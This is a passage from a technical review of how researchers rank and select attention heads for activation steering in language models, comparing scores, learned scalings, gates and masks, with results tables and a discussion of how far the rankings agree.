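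Other experiments support the steering direction and the top of the head ranking. On GSM8K, steering all eight heads raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9%, while reversing the sign of the edit lowered it to 46.8%. Steering only the highest-ranked head raised accuracy to 75.1%, more than half of the gain from all eight.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks heads reliably only within a layer, because it ignores how later layers transform a head's contribution. This transformation is greater for heads further from the output. They add up the positive scores in each layer, and the resulting profile is nearly flat for two thirds of the network and rises steeply over the last four to six layers. From this profile they derive a few candidate bands of layers, all ending at the last layer, and choose the band's first layer by trying steering with each candidate on 300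 development problems. They use the score to select heads within the band.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best-performing band was the last layer alone, where the direct path accounts for nearly all of a head's effect on the output because only one feed-forward block follows. That layer has 32 heads, so if the control used the same band, a random eight would share two heads with the selected eight on average, which would make the control harder to beat.

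### Rebuilding a head's output from words

A score can use a set of words related to a concept instead of the logit of one token. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a head's output can be reconstructed from the unembedding vectors of those words. *LocUS* uses this measure to choose heads for steering.

*LocUS* first collects about 140 words whose frequency differs most between texts with the property and texts without it. An algorithm then picks the word whose vector best matches the head's contributions over all the calibration examples, and fits the contributions with it. It next picks the word that best matches the remainder, refits with both, and continues up to 50 words. Let the columns of $Y$ be the head's contributions to the residual stream, after normalisation, $U$ the matrix of word vectors and $C$ the fitted coefficients. The score is the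 explained-variance ratio

$$e(l,h) = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - UC \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Even the best heads score low. On film reviews with DeepSeek-7B, the top head scored 0.111 and the next 0.092. These scores are still well above chance, since 50 word vectors out of 140 would account for roughly 1% to 3% of a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

The score is a proportion, so it measures how much of a head's writing concerns the chosen words, not how strongly the head writes. It also ignores sign, so a head that suppresses "terrible" can score as high as one that promotes it. Finally, the score depends on the word list. The words that best matched the top head above were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which describe the topic of the reviews more than their sentiment.

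*Head Pursuit* compares the score with a DLA-like alternative, the mean logit that a head gives to the concept's words. Basile and colleagues selected heads in Mistral-7B by each method and reversed the sign of their contributions. Reversing 32 heads selected by the score reduced toxic outputs to 66% of their original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Heads selected by mean logit reduced them to 71% and 68%, and random heads from the same layers as the selected ones left them at 113% and 95%. The mean logit did better than the score in only one of six comparisons, which covered two sets of prompts and three numbers of heads.

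A second experiment used heads that write country names and tested the model on trivia. Reversing the heads with the highest explained variance damaged answers that were countries more than other answers. Reversing the heads with the highest mean logits damaged both about equally. A high mean logit may therefore indicate a head that matters for answering in general.

*LocUS* adds a difference-in-means vector at every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean, which selected 32 to 49 heads in models with 960 or 1,024. The full method also confines each head's vector to the directions of its best-matching words, and a reduced version skips that step. The table compares both versions with ITI applied to the same number of heads. Lower is better for all three tasks: the percentage of toxic answers, the percentage of positive reviews, and a sycophancy score from 0 to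 100. The number in brackets is perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary language.

| Task and model | Unsteered | ITI | Selection only | Full LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 23.7 (7.2) | 10.2 (8.1) | 0.3 (13.0) | 2.0 (8.2) |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek-7B | 24.1 (10.7) | 33.2 (11.0) | 3.6 (12.8) | 2.6 (13.5) |
| Toxicity, Llama-8B | 13.2 (9.4) | 14.5 (9.8) | 1.6 (12.1) | 2.0 (14.3) |
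| Positive reviews, Mistral-7B | 63.0 (6.8) | 44.4 (6.8) | 1.2 (11.2) | 0.9 (11.6) |
| Positive reviews, DeepSeek-7B | 65.8 (8.3) | 20.2 (8.5) | 1.3 (12.9) | 0.7 (13.8) |
| Positive reviews, Llama-8B | 67.5 (8.5) | 18.5 (8.8) | 7.0 (16.1) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 (7.2) | 58.5 (7.6) | 59.3 (8.3) | 52.0 (8.7) |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 (10.7) | 37.4 (11.4) | 31.5 (12.7) | 14.9 (20.4) |
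| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 (9.4) | 82.1 (9.8) | 82.2 (11.0) | 83.8 (11.4) |

Full LocUS beat ITI in eight of the nine cases, and selection alone beat it in seven. The full method did not beat ITI on sycophancy in Llama-8B, where it made the model slightly more sycophantic. No other method changed that score much either, so the failure is probably due to the steering vector and is weak evidence about the choice of heads.

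LocUS's gains came with less fluent output. Its perplexity was higher than ITI's in every case, and for sycophancy on DeepSeek-7B it was nearly double. LocUS's tuning accepted any strength that kept perplexity below twice its normal value, while ITI used its published range of strengths and stayed far below that limit. Part of the difference between them may be that LocUS steered harder. Toxicity on Mistral-7B is the fairest comparison because the perplexities are almost equal (8.2 for LocUS and 8.1 for ITI). LocUS left 2.0% of answers toxic, compared with 10.2% for ITI. The full method's restriction to word directions contributes to that result, since head selection alone raised perplexity to 13.0.

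*LocUS* also tested the word-restricted edit on all heads, rescaled so that the total push was roughly the same. Editing only the selected heads did better in eight of nine cases. Like ITI's original comparison of selected heads with all heads, this result favours editing a few heads but doesn't show that the selected heads were the right ones to edit. The random controls in *Head Pursuit* partly address this, though with a different edit.

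### Properties without a vocabulary

Scores based on the unembedding matrix suit properties that favour particular words, such as toxicity and sentiment. Truthfulness largely does not favour particular words, because "Paris" is the true answer to one question and a false answer to another. *LocUS* lists its dependence on particular words as its main limitation. COMPASS avoids a fixed word list, but it would also fail if correct and incorrect answers started with the same tokens, because $p_+ - p_-$ would be close to zero.

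One way around this is to replace the word vectors with a direction for the concept itself. In Scalable Attention Module Discovery, the method of Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, a head's score is the average cosine similarity between its contribution to the residual stream and a concept vector $c$:

$$S(l,h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \cos\!\big(W_O^{l,h} z^{l,h}(x),\; c\big)$$

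The vector $c$ can be a difference in means or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into interpretable features. Su and colleagues then multiply the contributions of the top few heads, often five, by a constant. For a "French" direction in Gemma-2-2B, a multiplier of −1 cut the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85% to under 2%. Amplifying a set of "reasoning" heads raised GSM8K performance by only 1.6%.

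Cosine similarity ignores the size of a head's contribution, so a head that writes very little can rank first. Using one vector for all layers also assumes that the concept has the same direction at every depth. If a head writes the concept in a form that later layers convert, the score misses that head, as DLA does.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, avoid comparing depths by working inside one layer. They look for the layer at which the difference-in-means vector for a persona, such as humorous or sycophantic, changes direction sharply and then stays stable. Let $v_h$ be the difference-in-means vector of head $h$ in that layer. The layer's attention heads together contribute $V = \sum_h W_O^{l,h} v_h$, and each head's score is its alignment with that total:

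$$s_h = \langle W_O^{l,h} v_h,\; V \rangle$$

The scores in a layer add up to $\lVert V \rVert^2$, so each score is one head's share of the layer's total difference. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in a single layer scored highest for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads.

Heads with higher scores tended to have larger effects on the persona when steered one at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the high-scoring heads weakened the persona, while zeroing random heads did not. Izawa and colleagues also compared how strongly they could change a persona while keeping the text coherent. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 cases. Most of the alternatives were coarser sites, such as the residual stream or the layer's whole attention output, so these results support steering heads more than they support this way of ranking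 them.

Restricting the intervention to one layer can work poorly in other settings. In the *LocUS* experiments, the method had little effect on sentiment or sycophancy in most models at its published strengths, though it gave the best toxicity result on DeepSeek-7B (1.6%). Izawa and colleagues also found that two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have such heads in several layers. Each head's score is relative to its own layer's total, so the scores don't provide a common scale for choosing among those layers.

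## Learned scaling factors and gates

The scores so far are measured on a model without training it for the task. Another approach multiplies each head's output by a trainable factor, trains these factors on the target task while the model's weights stay frozen, and ranks the heads by the learned values. The idea comes from pruning. In 2019, Voita and colleagues learned a mask for each head, with a penalty to reduce the number of heads the model used, according to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

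### How LoFiT selects heads

LoFiT, the method of Yin and colleagues, trains twice, first to choose the heads and then to edit them:

1. Give every head a vector $A$ with one entry for each component of $z$, starting from small random values. Replace the head's output with $(1 + A) \odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies component by component.
2. Train all these vectors together on a few hundred examples. The training minimises the task loss plus an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries and pushes them toward zero.
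3. Score each head by the norm $\lVert A \rVert$ and keep the top K.
4. Discard the scalings. Give each chosen head an offset vector $v$, train the offsets on the same examples, and add them to $z$ at every token.

Yin and colleagues also tried training offsets at every head and ranking the heads by the norm of $v$, which would match the final edit, but this worked less well. They suggest this is because scaling can only amplify or suppress what a head already represents, which may prevent overfitting during head selection.

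### What the learned norm measures

The first steps of training are closely related to ablation. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the task loss. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to entry $k$ of $A$, at $A = 0$, is

$$g_k = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ z_k\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} \right]$$

with a sum over token positions. Adding up the entries gives the average of $z \cdot \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$. This is gradient times activation, whose negative estimates the effect of zeroing the head. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives $A = -\eta g$, so the norm initially ranks heads by $\lVert g \rVert$, much as an estimate of zero ablation would.

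In both rankings, opposite effects on different examples cancel, unlike in the score of Michel and colleagues. Opposite effects within a head also cancel in the estimated effect of zeroing the whole head, but not in the norm. If $g = (1, -1)$, the estimated effect is zero, but the norm is about 1.4, because scaling one component up and the other down would lower the loss.

This makes the score depend on the head's coordinate axes, which are arbitrary. Rotating a head's output and reversing the rotation in $W_O^{l,h}$ leaves the model unchanged, but a 45-degree rotation can turn $g = (1, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$. A single multiplier for the whole head avoids this problem because $z \cdot \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$ does not change under rotation.

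LoFiT uses AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so the first step moves nearly every entry by the same amount. Differences build up later, because an entry whose gradient has the same sign in every batch moves steadily, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth. The norm therefore probably depends on how consistent a head's gradient is as well as on how large it is.

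Longer training also accounts for interactions between heads. Suppose two heads contribute 2 and 1 to the right answer's logit lead, each has a single multiplier, and the lead has to grow by 1. Plain gradient descent without a penalty increases the multipliers by 0.4 and 0.2, in proportion to the heads' contributions. An L1 penalty favours increases of 0.5 and 0, which produce the same lead with a smaller total change. The second head then scores zero, although ablating it would reduce the lead by half as much as ablating the first.

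Exact ablation measures how much worse the model gets without a head, while scaling factors are trained to improve the model. An essential head can therefore have a scaling adjustment near zero if its output is already about the right size for the task.

Several other things affect the norm:

- **Starting values.** A head that receives no consistent gradient keeps roughly its random starting values. In LoFiT these are about 0.001. On one task, 300 examples in batches of eight for five epochs make about 190 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.0005 an entry that moves steadily can reach about 0.1, so the starting values should matter little.
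- **The penalty.** At the optimum, an entry stays at zero unless its gradient there is larger than $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ leaves few heads to rank, and a small one spreads the scaling over many.
- **The size of the output.** To add one unit to the residual stream, a head that contributes 5 units needs a scaling of 0.2 and a head that contributes 0.5 needs a scaling of 2. Early gradients favour the stronger head, but if training continues until both make the same change, the weaker head has the larger norm.

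The arbitrary scale of $z$ changes how long an offset must be to have a given effect, but not what a given $A$ does. This may be another reason why scalings rank heads better than offset norms do.

### Testing the choice of heads

To compare ways of choosing heads, Yin and colleagues trained offsets for each selection using the same method. They used TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (questions whose answers follow from an invented fact in the prompt) and CLUTRR (working out how two characters in a story are related). They edited about 3% of the heads in each model, or between 16 and 48 heads. The table shows the percentage of correct answers (MC1 for TruthfulQA).

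| Task and model | Learned scalings | ITI's probes | Offset norms | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-7B | 60.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 46.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-13B | 56.7 | 56.5 | 40.1 | 54.3 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma-7B | 69.4 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.2 |
| MQuAKE, Llama-2-7B | 73.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| MQuAKE, Llama-2-13B | 76.2 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 67.1 |
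| CLUTRR, Gemma-7B | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| CLUTRR, Llama-2-7B | 89.7 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| CLUTRR, Llama-2-13B | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 73.4 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

Learned scalings have the best average and beat ITI's probes in eight of the nine rows, but the margins are small. A trained edit makes up for much of a poor choice of heads, so even offsets at random heads raise the average to 69.4, from 38.5 without any edit. Three of the eight wins over ITI's probes are by 1 point or less, and each figure has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, given test sets of 450 to 864 questions, or 407 in each of two folds for TruthfulQA.

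The methods' ranking also depends on the task. On CLUTRR, random heads beat ITI's probe heads in all three models, and in Llama-2-13B they also beat the heads with the largest scalings. On MQuAKE with Gemma-7B, whole layers chosen by probing did best, at 71.2%, ahead of selection by scalings, ITI's probes or offset norms. Probing for whole layers did badly elsewhere and averaged 67.2%, below random selection.

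Most of the gap between learned scalings and offset norms comes from one result on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-13B, where the heads with the largest offsets reached 40.1%, far below random heads. Without that result, offset norms average 73.6%, compared with 73.8% for ITI's probes and 75.5% for learned scalings. Ranking heads by offset norm may therefore usually work nearly as well as ranking them by learned scaling but occasionally fail badly, which would fit the overfitting explanation.

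LoFiT's figures average only two random seeds, and they come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. Yin and colleagues don't report the spread across random selections of heads, so a different draw might have changed the comparison. They also tried spreading the random heads evenly over the layers and drawing them more often from important layers, but both did worse than a uniform draw. None of the other rankings they compared was causal, which is a more serious gap. Gradient times activation takes little compute and is roughly where LoFiT's training starts, so comparing against it would have been the natural way to test whether training the scalings improves the ranking.

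Heads chosen for one task often do worse on another task than heads chosen for that task. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, using another task's heads lowered accuracy in all three models tested, by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA. On CLUTRR, it made little difference.

### Gates that sort heads by role

LoFiT's norm ignores sign, so a head that training suppresses can rank as high as one it amplifies. This does no harm if the next step trains a new offset, but it matters when deciding whether to strengthen a head or remove it.

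*Causal Head Gating* multiplies each head's output by a learned gate $G$ between 0 and 1. A gate can end up near 1 because the task depends on the head, or because the head makes no difference and nothing moved the gate. To tell these cases apart, the method first trains the gates on next-token prediction alone. It then trains two versions from that starting point, one with a small extra term that pushes every gate toward 1 ($G^+$) and one with a term that pushes every gate toward 0 ($G^-$).

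| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays on despite pressure to turn it off, and an interfering head stays off despite pressure to turn it on. An irrelevant head turns on or off depending on which pressure is applied.

The researchers checked these roles by ablation in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. Starting from the gates in $G^+$, they switched the heads' gates between 0 and 1 in order of each score and measured the log-probability of the right answer. Turning off facilitating heads lowered this log-probability, turning off irrelevant heads left it about the same, and turning off interfering heads raised it until none were left.

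This confirms the method's interpretation of the gates in the model they were trained in. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary model, because the test started from $G^+$, where some heads were already off or turned down. A head that is irrelevant there might matter when all the others are fully on, or the reverse.

Facilitation scores may also be too coarse for picking a few heads. On mathematics, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 25.6% on syntax and 27.4% on commonsense questions. Since a gate cannot exceed 1, many of the most useful heads could have nearly the same score. This limit also prevents the method from finding heads that would help if their output were larger.

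A contrastive version narrows the choice of heads by training one set of gates to preserve performance on one form of a task and destroy it on another. In experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model either received an instruction, such as to give a word's opposite, or had to infer the task from worked examples. The researchers trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth.

The results were uneven. Gates trained to disable instructions cut accuracy on turning singular words into plurals from 98% to 0% when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92% when it gave examples. Gates trained to disable examples cut accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but also cut accuracy with an instruction to 21%. Across six held-out tasks, performance with the prompt form meant to be preserved held up on three tasks for one set of gates and four for the other. The gates are themselves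 the intervention, so there is no mismatch between selecting heads and editing them, but the gates can only turn heads down.

### Signed scalars

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, allow the multiplier to be negative or greater than one. They edit an activation $h$ as

$$h \leftarrow (1 + \beta \alpha)\, h$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned scalar for each location and $\beta$ sets the strength and direction for the whole model. With $\beta = 1$ the model should prefer the right answer to a particular wrong one, and with $\beta = -1$ it should prefer the wrong one. For example, the prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital, with "Warsaw" and "London" as the two answers.

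The training objective has three parts:

- **Effectiveness** penalises the scalars if the intended answer does not lead by at least a margin $m$ in logits, for either sign of $\beta$.
- **Faithfulness** penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unedited model.
- **Minimality** is an L1 penalty on the scalars.

Including both directions should make the score better suited to steering, because a scalar that increases the right answer's lead only by making the model more confident in general doesn't help in the reverse direction. The faithfulness term also penalizes side effects, which LoFiT's selection step does not do.

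Most of the experiments scaled the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer at each token position, rather than the outputs of single heads. In GPT2-XL, scaling one type of site across 48 layers and 19 token positions takes 912 scalars, while a steering vector at each location takes about 1.46 million parameters. Across a range of training settings, scalars accounted for about half of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness and about 85% of those between effectiveness and minimality.

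Scalars did worse than steering vectors in a closer comparison on the capitals task. Stoehr and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and measured the average shortfall from flipping the answer in both directions, where zero is perfect. On new prompts with the same wording, the shortfall was 1.57 logits for scalars and 0.12 for steering vectors. On differently worded prompts, it was 2.66 and 2.16, respectively. Locations that matter when scaled may therefore still need an additive edit to steer well.

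They also used scores from other methods as scalars and varied only $\beta$. For one prompt about a capital, scores from patching and attribution patching steered the model successfully on that prompt and on one about another country, but scores from direct logit attribution did not. One example is too little to rank the methods, though this test is a quick way to check whether a method's scores also work for intervention.

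Stoehr and colleagues warn that the size of the scalars depends heavily on the training settings. Noisier starting values, a larger margin, more epochs or a weaker L1 penalty move the scalars further from zero. A fixed cut-off would therefore select different numbers of heads under different settings, whereas a top-K rule would select different heads only if the settings changed their ranking. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on two synthetic tasks.

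### Choosing heads while training the edit

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, criticise LoFiT for choosing heads by one kind of edit and then restarting with another. LoFiT also fixes K in advance and cannot change its choice of heads while it trains the offsets. Their method, JoLA, trains the selection and the edit together:

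$$z \leftarrow (1 + g_m\, m) \odot z + g_a\, a$$

The vectors $m$ and $a$ scale and shift each head's output, and each vector has its own gate. During training, each gate's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. The training loss includes a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the expected number of nonzero gates. If editing a head lowers the rest of the loss by less than the penalty it adds, training gradually pushes that head's gates to zero. The number of heads that remain therefore depends on $\lambda$, which replaces the choice of K. At inference, the remaining gates take their average values.

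With 200 training examples per task, JoLA did much better than LoFiT. The table also includes LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small updates to the model's weights. The first two measures are percentages of correct answers, and the third is BLEU, which measures how much the generated text overlaps with reference text.

| Model and benchmark | No training | LoRA | LoFiT | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
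| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | 53.7 | 66.6 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 40.0 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generation | 12.6 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense | 78.7 | 78.3 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 37.2 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generation | 14.0 | 19.5 | 12.3 | 24.0 |

LoFiT did worse than the untrained model in four of the six rows. This is hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' own results, in which LoFiT was within 1.3 points of LoRA on average across four commonsense, reading and mathematics datasets for both Llama 2 models. Lai and colleagues averaged each method over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the score of a method that works well only with careful tuning. Robustness to hyperparameter choice is useful, but the table probably understates how well LoFiT performs when well tuned.

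The table also doesn't show that JoLA finds better heads, because JoLA applies a different edit as well. Training JoLA's edit at LoFiT's heads, or at random ones, would isolate the effect of selection. Lai and colleagues instead removed the gates, which lowered performance and shows that selective editing works better than editing without selection. They also report that JoLA beat three head-selection methods borrowed from pruning, especially with little data, and that separate gates for scaling and shifting worked better than a shared one.

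In a further test, Yin and colleagues found that offsets contributed more to performance than scalings did. In their comparison of selection methods, however, selecting heads by scalings worked better than selecting them by offsets. The most effective edit to apply may not be the best one for selecting heads, because selection fits parameters at every head and so has more opportunity to overfit.

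*AURA* (2026), a later method for speech models, keeps JoLA's pair of gates to select which heads to edit. Fixed gates apply the same intervention at every token, so AURA varies the strength of the edit as the model generates text.

### Masks for removing or patching heads

Other researchers train masks that are strictly on or off. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so they run the model with the hard mask but compute gradients as if the mask were a smooth function of an underlying score. These scores can then rank the heads. Each score's gradient is again computed from $z \cdot \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$, but other heads are already switched off during training, so the gradient accounts for their absence.

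*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses such masks to find heads that let misleading words in a prompt pull the model away from the right answer. Training rewards masks that restore the right answer's lead by zeroing the selected heads. The researchers rank heads by their mask scores and zero the top 80, a number they chose on held-out data to balance recovery against damage on ordinary prompts. Because training also zeroes heads, the scores measure the effect of the same edit used in the final intervention.

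Training a mask for too long can damage the model, so *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for similar heads, stops changing the mask once the model prefers the intended continuation. Methods also differ in their starting values. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which looks for heads that a task can do without, starts every gate almost fully on, at about 0.99, so that pruning begins from the full model, while *AURA* starts its gates near an uncommitted state. If two heads do the same job, these choices could influence which of them the method keeps.

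Masks can also select heads for patching. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks an item from a list. For example, they took the heads' query vectors from a prompt about finding a fruit and put them into a prompt about finding a vehicle, to see whether the model would choose a fruit instead. Patching one head was often too weak because other heads counteracted it, so they trained a sparse mask over all the heads jointly. Patching the selected heads produced the intended choice in 86% of tests. The same heads worked almost as well for choosing people by profession (84%) but failed for choosing words that rhyme (4%).

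In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare their selected heads with equally large random sets from the same layers, a control missing from most of these studies. They add a concept vector to a model's activations at one of ten positions and ask the model which position changed, if any. One mask selects 32 heads whose outputs, when patched from an altered run into a normal one, make the model report a change. Another selects 32 heads for suppressing such reports. In all three models tested, both masks had larger effects on validation data than the random sets. At least for patching, then, the choice of heads matters beyond the choice of layers. Zou and colleagues did not use the masks to place a fixed steering vector, which would be a different edit.

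## How far the rankings agree

If two scores picked the same heads, a researcher could use whichever took less computation. Studies that compare scores measure agreement either over all heads or only among the top K, and the same two rankings can agree on one measure and disagree on the other.

### Measures and their chance levels

Spearman's rank correlation compares how two scores order all the heads. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks, so a few heads with very large scores can dominate it.

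A steering method edits only the top K heads, so Jaccard similarity is closer to what matters in practice. If two sets of K heads have $m$ heads in common, it is

$$J = \frac{m}{2K - m}$$

Two sets of equal size that share half their heads have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/3. Two random sets of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share $K^2/N$ heads on average. For 48 heads out of 1,024, that is 2.25 heads, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02, and only about 2% of random pairs share six or more.

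Two sets of heads overlap more by chance if both come from the same part of the model. For example, eight layers of 32 heads contain 256 heads, and two random sets of 48 from those layers share nine on average, a Jaccard similarity of 0.10. Two scores agree on heads, and not merely on layers, only if their overlap exceeds that of random sets from the same layers.

Two scores can correlate highly over all heads but share few of their top heads. Suppose two scores place the same 512 heads in the top half of a model with 1,024 heads, but their orderings within each half are independent. Their rank correlation is 0.75, yet their top 48s share only 4.5 heads on average, a Jaccard similarity of 0.05. This could easily happen with real scores, since any two scores that rise with depth will correlate over the whole model.

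Two methods can also agree on the top heads when their full rankings correlate less well. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. Spearman's rank correlation was only 0.60, but the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, and Pearson's correlation was 0.983. Patching effects are close to zero for most heads, so the order of those heads is probably mostly noise. Spearman's correlation gives that noise as much weight as the order of the heads with large effects.

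### Three heads, four rankings

Scores can disagree even when there is no noise at all, because they measure different quantities. Consider three heads whose outputs differ between two classes of input along a single direction:

| Head | Difference between class means | Spread within each class | Gradient along the direction | Mean output along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 |
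| B | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Head A has a large, almost constant output with a tiny but very clean difference between the classes. B has a large, noisy difference. C has a moderate difference, and the answer is ten times as sensitive to it. If the classes are normal and equally common, and the gradient is the same on every input, the formulas from the earlier sections give these scores:

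| Head | Probe accuracy | Size of difference | Attribution patching | First step of learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| B | 69.1% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 84.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Order | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, B, A | A, B, C |

No two orders are the same. The size of the difference exactly reverses the probe ranking, and attribution patching exactly reverses learned scaling.

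The useful order depends on the edit. Multiplying a head's output by $1 + a$ changes the output measure by $a$ times the gradient times the output, or about $0.5a$, $0.2a$ and $0.1a$ for the three heads. Learned scaling and zero ablation both give this order. But A ranks first because of the part of its output that is the same for both classes. Scaling A changes the measure by $0.51a$ on one class and $0.49a$ on the other, so the effect barely depends on the property.

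Adding the difference-in-means vector at strength $\alpha$ changes the measure by $0.02\alpha$ for head A, $0.3\alpha$ for B and $0.8\alpha$ for C. This ranks the heads C, B, A, as attribution patching does. ITI instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation. If that is the standard deviation within each class, the effects are $0.005\alpha$, $0.3\alpha$ and $0.4\alpha$, which give the same ranking. Probe accuracy, the criterion ITI uses, would rank head A first, although ITI's edit has the least effect there.

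The probe ranking is the right one for monitoring, which aims to detect the property rather than change it. Ranking heads by the size of the difference would suit an additive edit only if the model's answer were equally sensitive to every head.

### Changing the metric or the source of a patch

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, measured how much the choice of heads depends on the details of patching. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 heads, solve 32 short arithmetic word problems step by step, and recorded every head's output at each token of the solution. They then patched these outputs, one head and one token at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately.

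For each part of speech in the solution, such as verbs or numbers, they kept the three heads whose patches worked best. Merging these lists gave about 12 heads per problem. They judged the patches by two metrics:

- how close the next-token probabilities came to those of the step-by-step run, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence;
- how much of the difference between the two runs in the right answer's logit lead the patch recovered.

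They also varied the source of the patches, taking them from the same problem, a different problem, or random vectors. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the selected sets, both for exact heads and for the layers that contain them.

| Sets compared | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, one metric against the other | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Different problem, one metric against the other | 0.41 | 0.64 |
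| Same problem against different problem, same metric | 0.41–0.44 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Same problem against different problem, other metric | 0.35–0.37 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Real outputs against random vectors | 0.09–0.12 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Random vectors, one metric against the other | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The layer figures are higher but are weaker evidence of agreement. Two random sets of twelve heads spread over 24 layers would share some layers by chance, giving a layer similarity of about 0.25. Sets chosen by their response to random vectors reached 0.42, probably because some layers are sensitive to any disturbance. For exact heads, the chance level is about 0.02, so 0.56 is strong agreement and even 0.35 is far above chance.

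The agreement between the metrics may be somewhat inflated because Dura and colleagues calculated both from the same patched runs. A quirk of one problem would then affect both rankings in the same way.

Sets that differ in half their heads can still have similar effects. Zeroing the heads chosen from same-problem patches cut accuracy on step-by-step solutions from 65.6% to 0% with one metric and to 6.3% with the other. Zeroing the heads from different-problem patches cut it to 9.4% and 6.3%. On 32 problems, these four results differ by at most three correct answers. Zeroing random heads cut accuracy only to 37.5%. Heads chosen by their response to random vectors overlapped little with the other sets, but zeroing them still cut accuracy to 12.5% and 28.1%. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two sets do different things, at least when the test is as destructive as zeroing a dozen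 heads in a small model.

Two versions of nominally the same score can also be unrelated if one of them is wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive way of zeroing heads with a corrected one that zeroes the head output before the output projection. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.057 between the two sets of effects over 144 heads, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. This is probably because the output matrix mixes the heads, so a slice of the vector after the projection doesn't correspond to any one head.

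### Natural and injected signals

Steering gives a model activations it might never produce itself, so the heads that matter for an injected signal could differ from those that matter for a natural one. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned small models to report the activation of one of the model's own neurons, a single unit in a feed-forward block. In some tests the neuron had the value the text gave it, and in others they overwrote that value during the run.

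One experiment ranked the later heads by how far the correlation between reported and actual values fell when each head's output was replaced with its mean. It did this once for natural values and once for injected ones. The top ten heads in the two rankings overlapped significantly more than random heads from the same layers did. The rankings therefore agree on heads as well as layers, though only partially, and the agreement was weakest for neurons in the middle layers.

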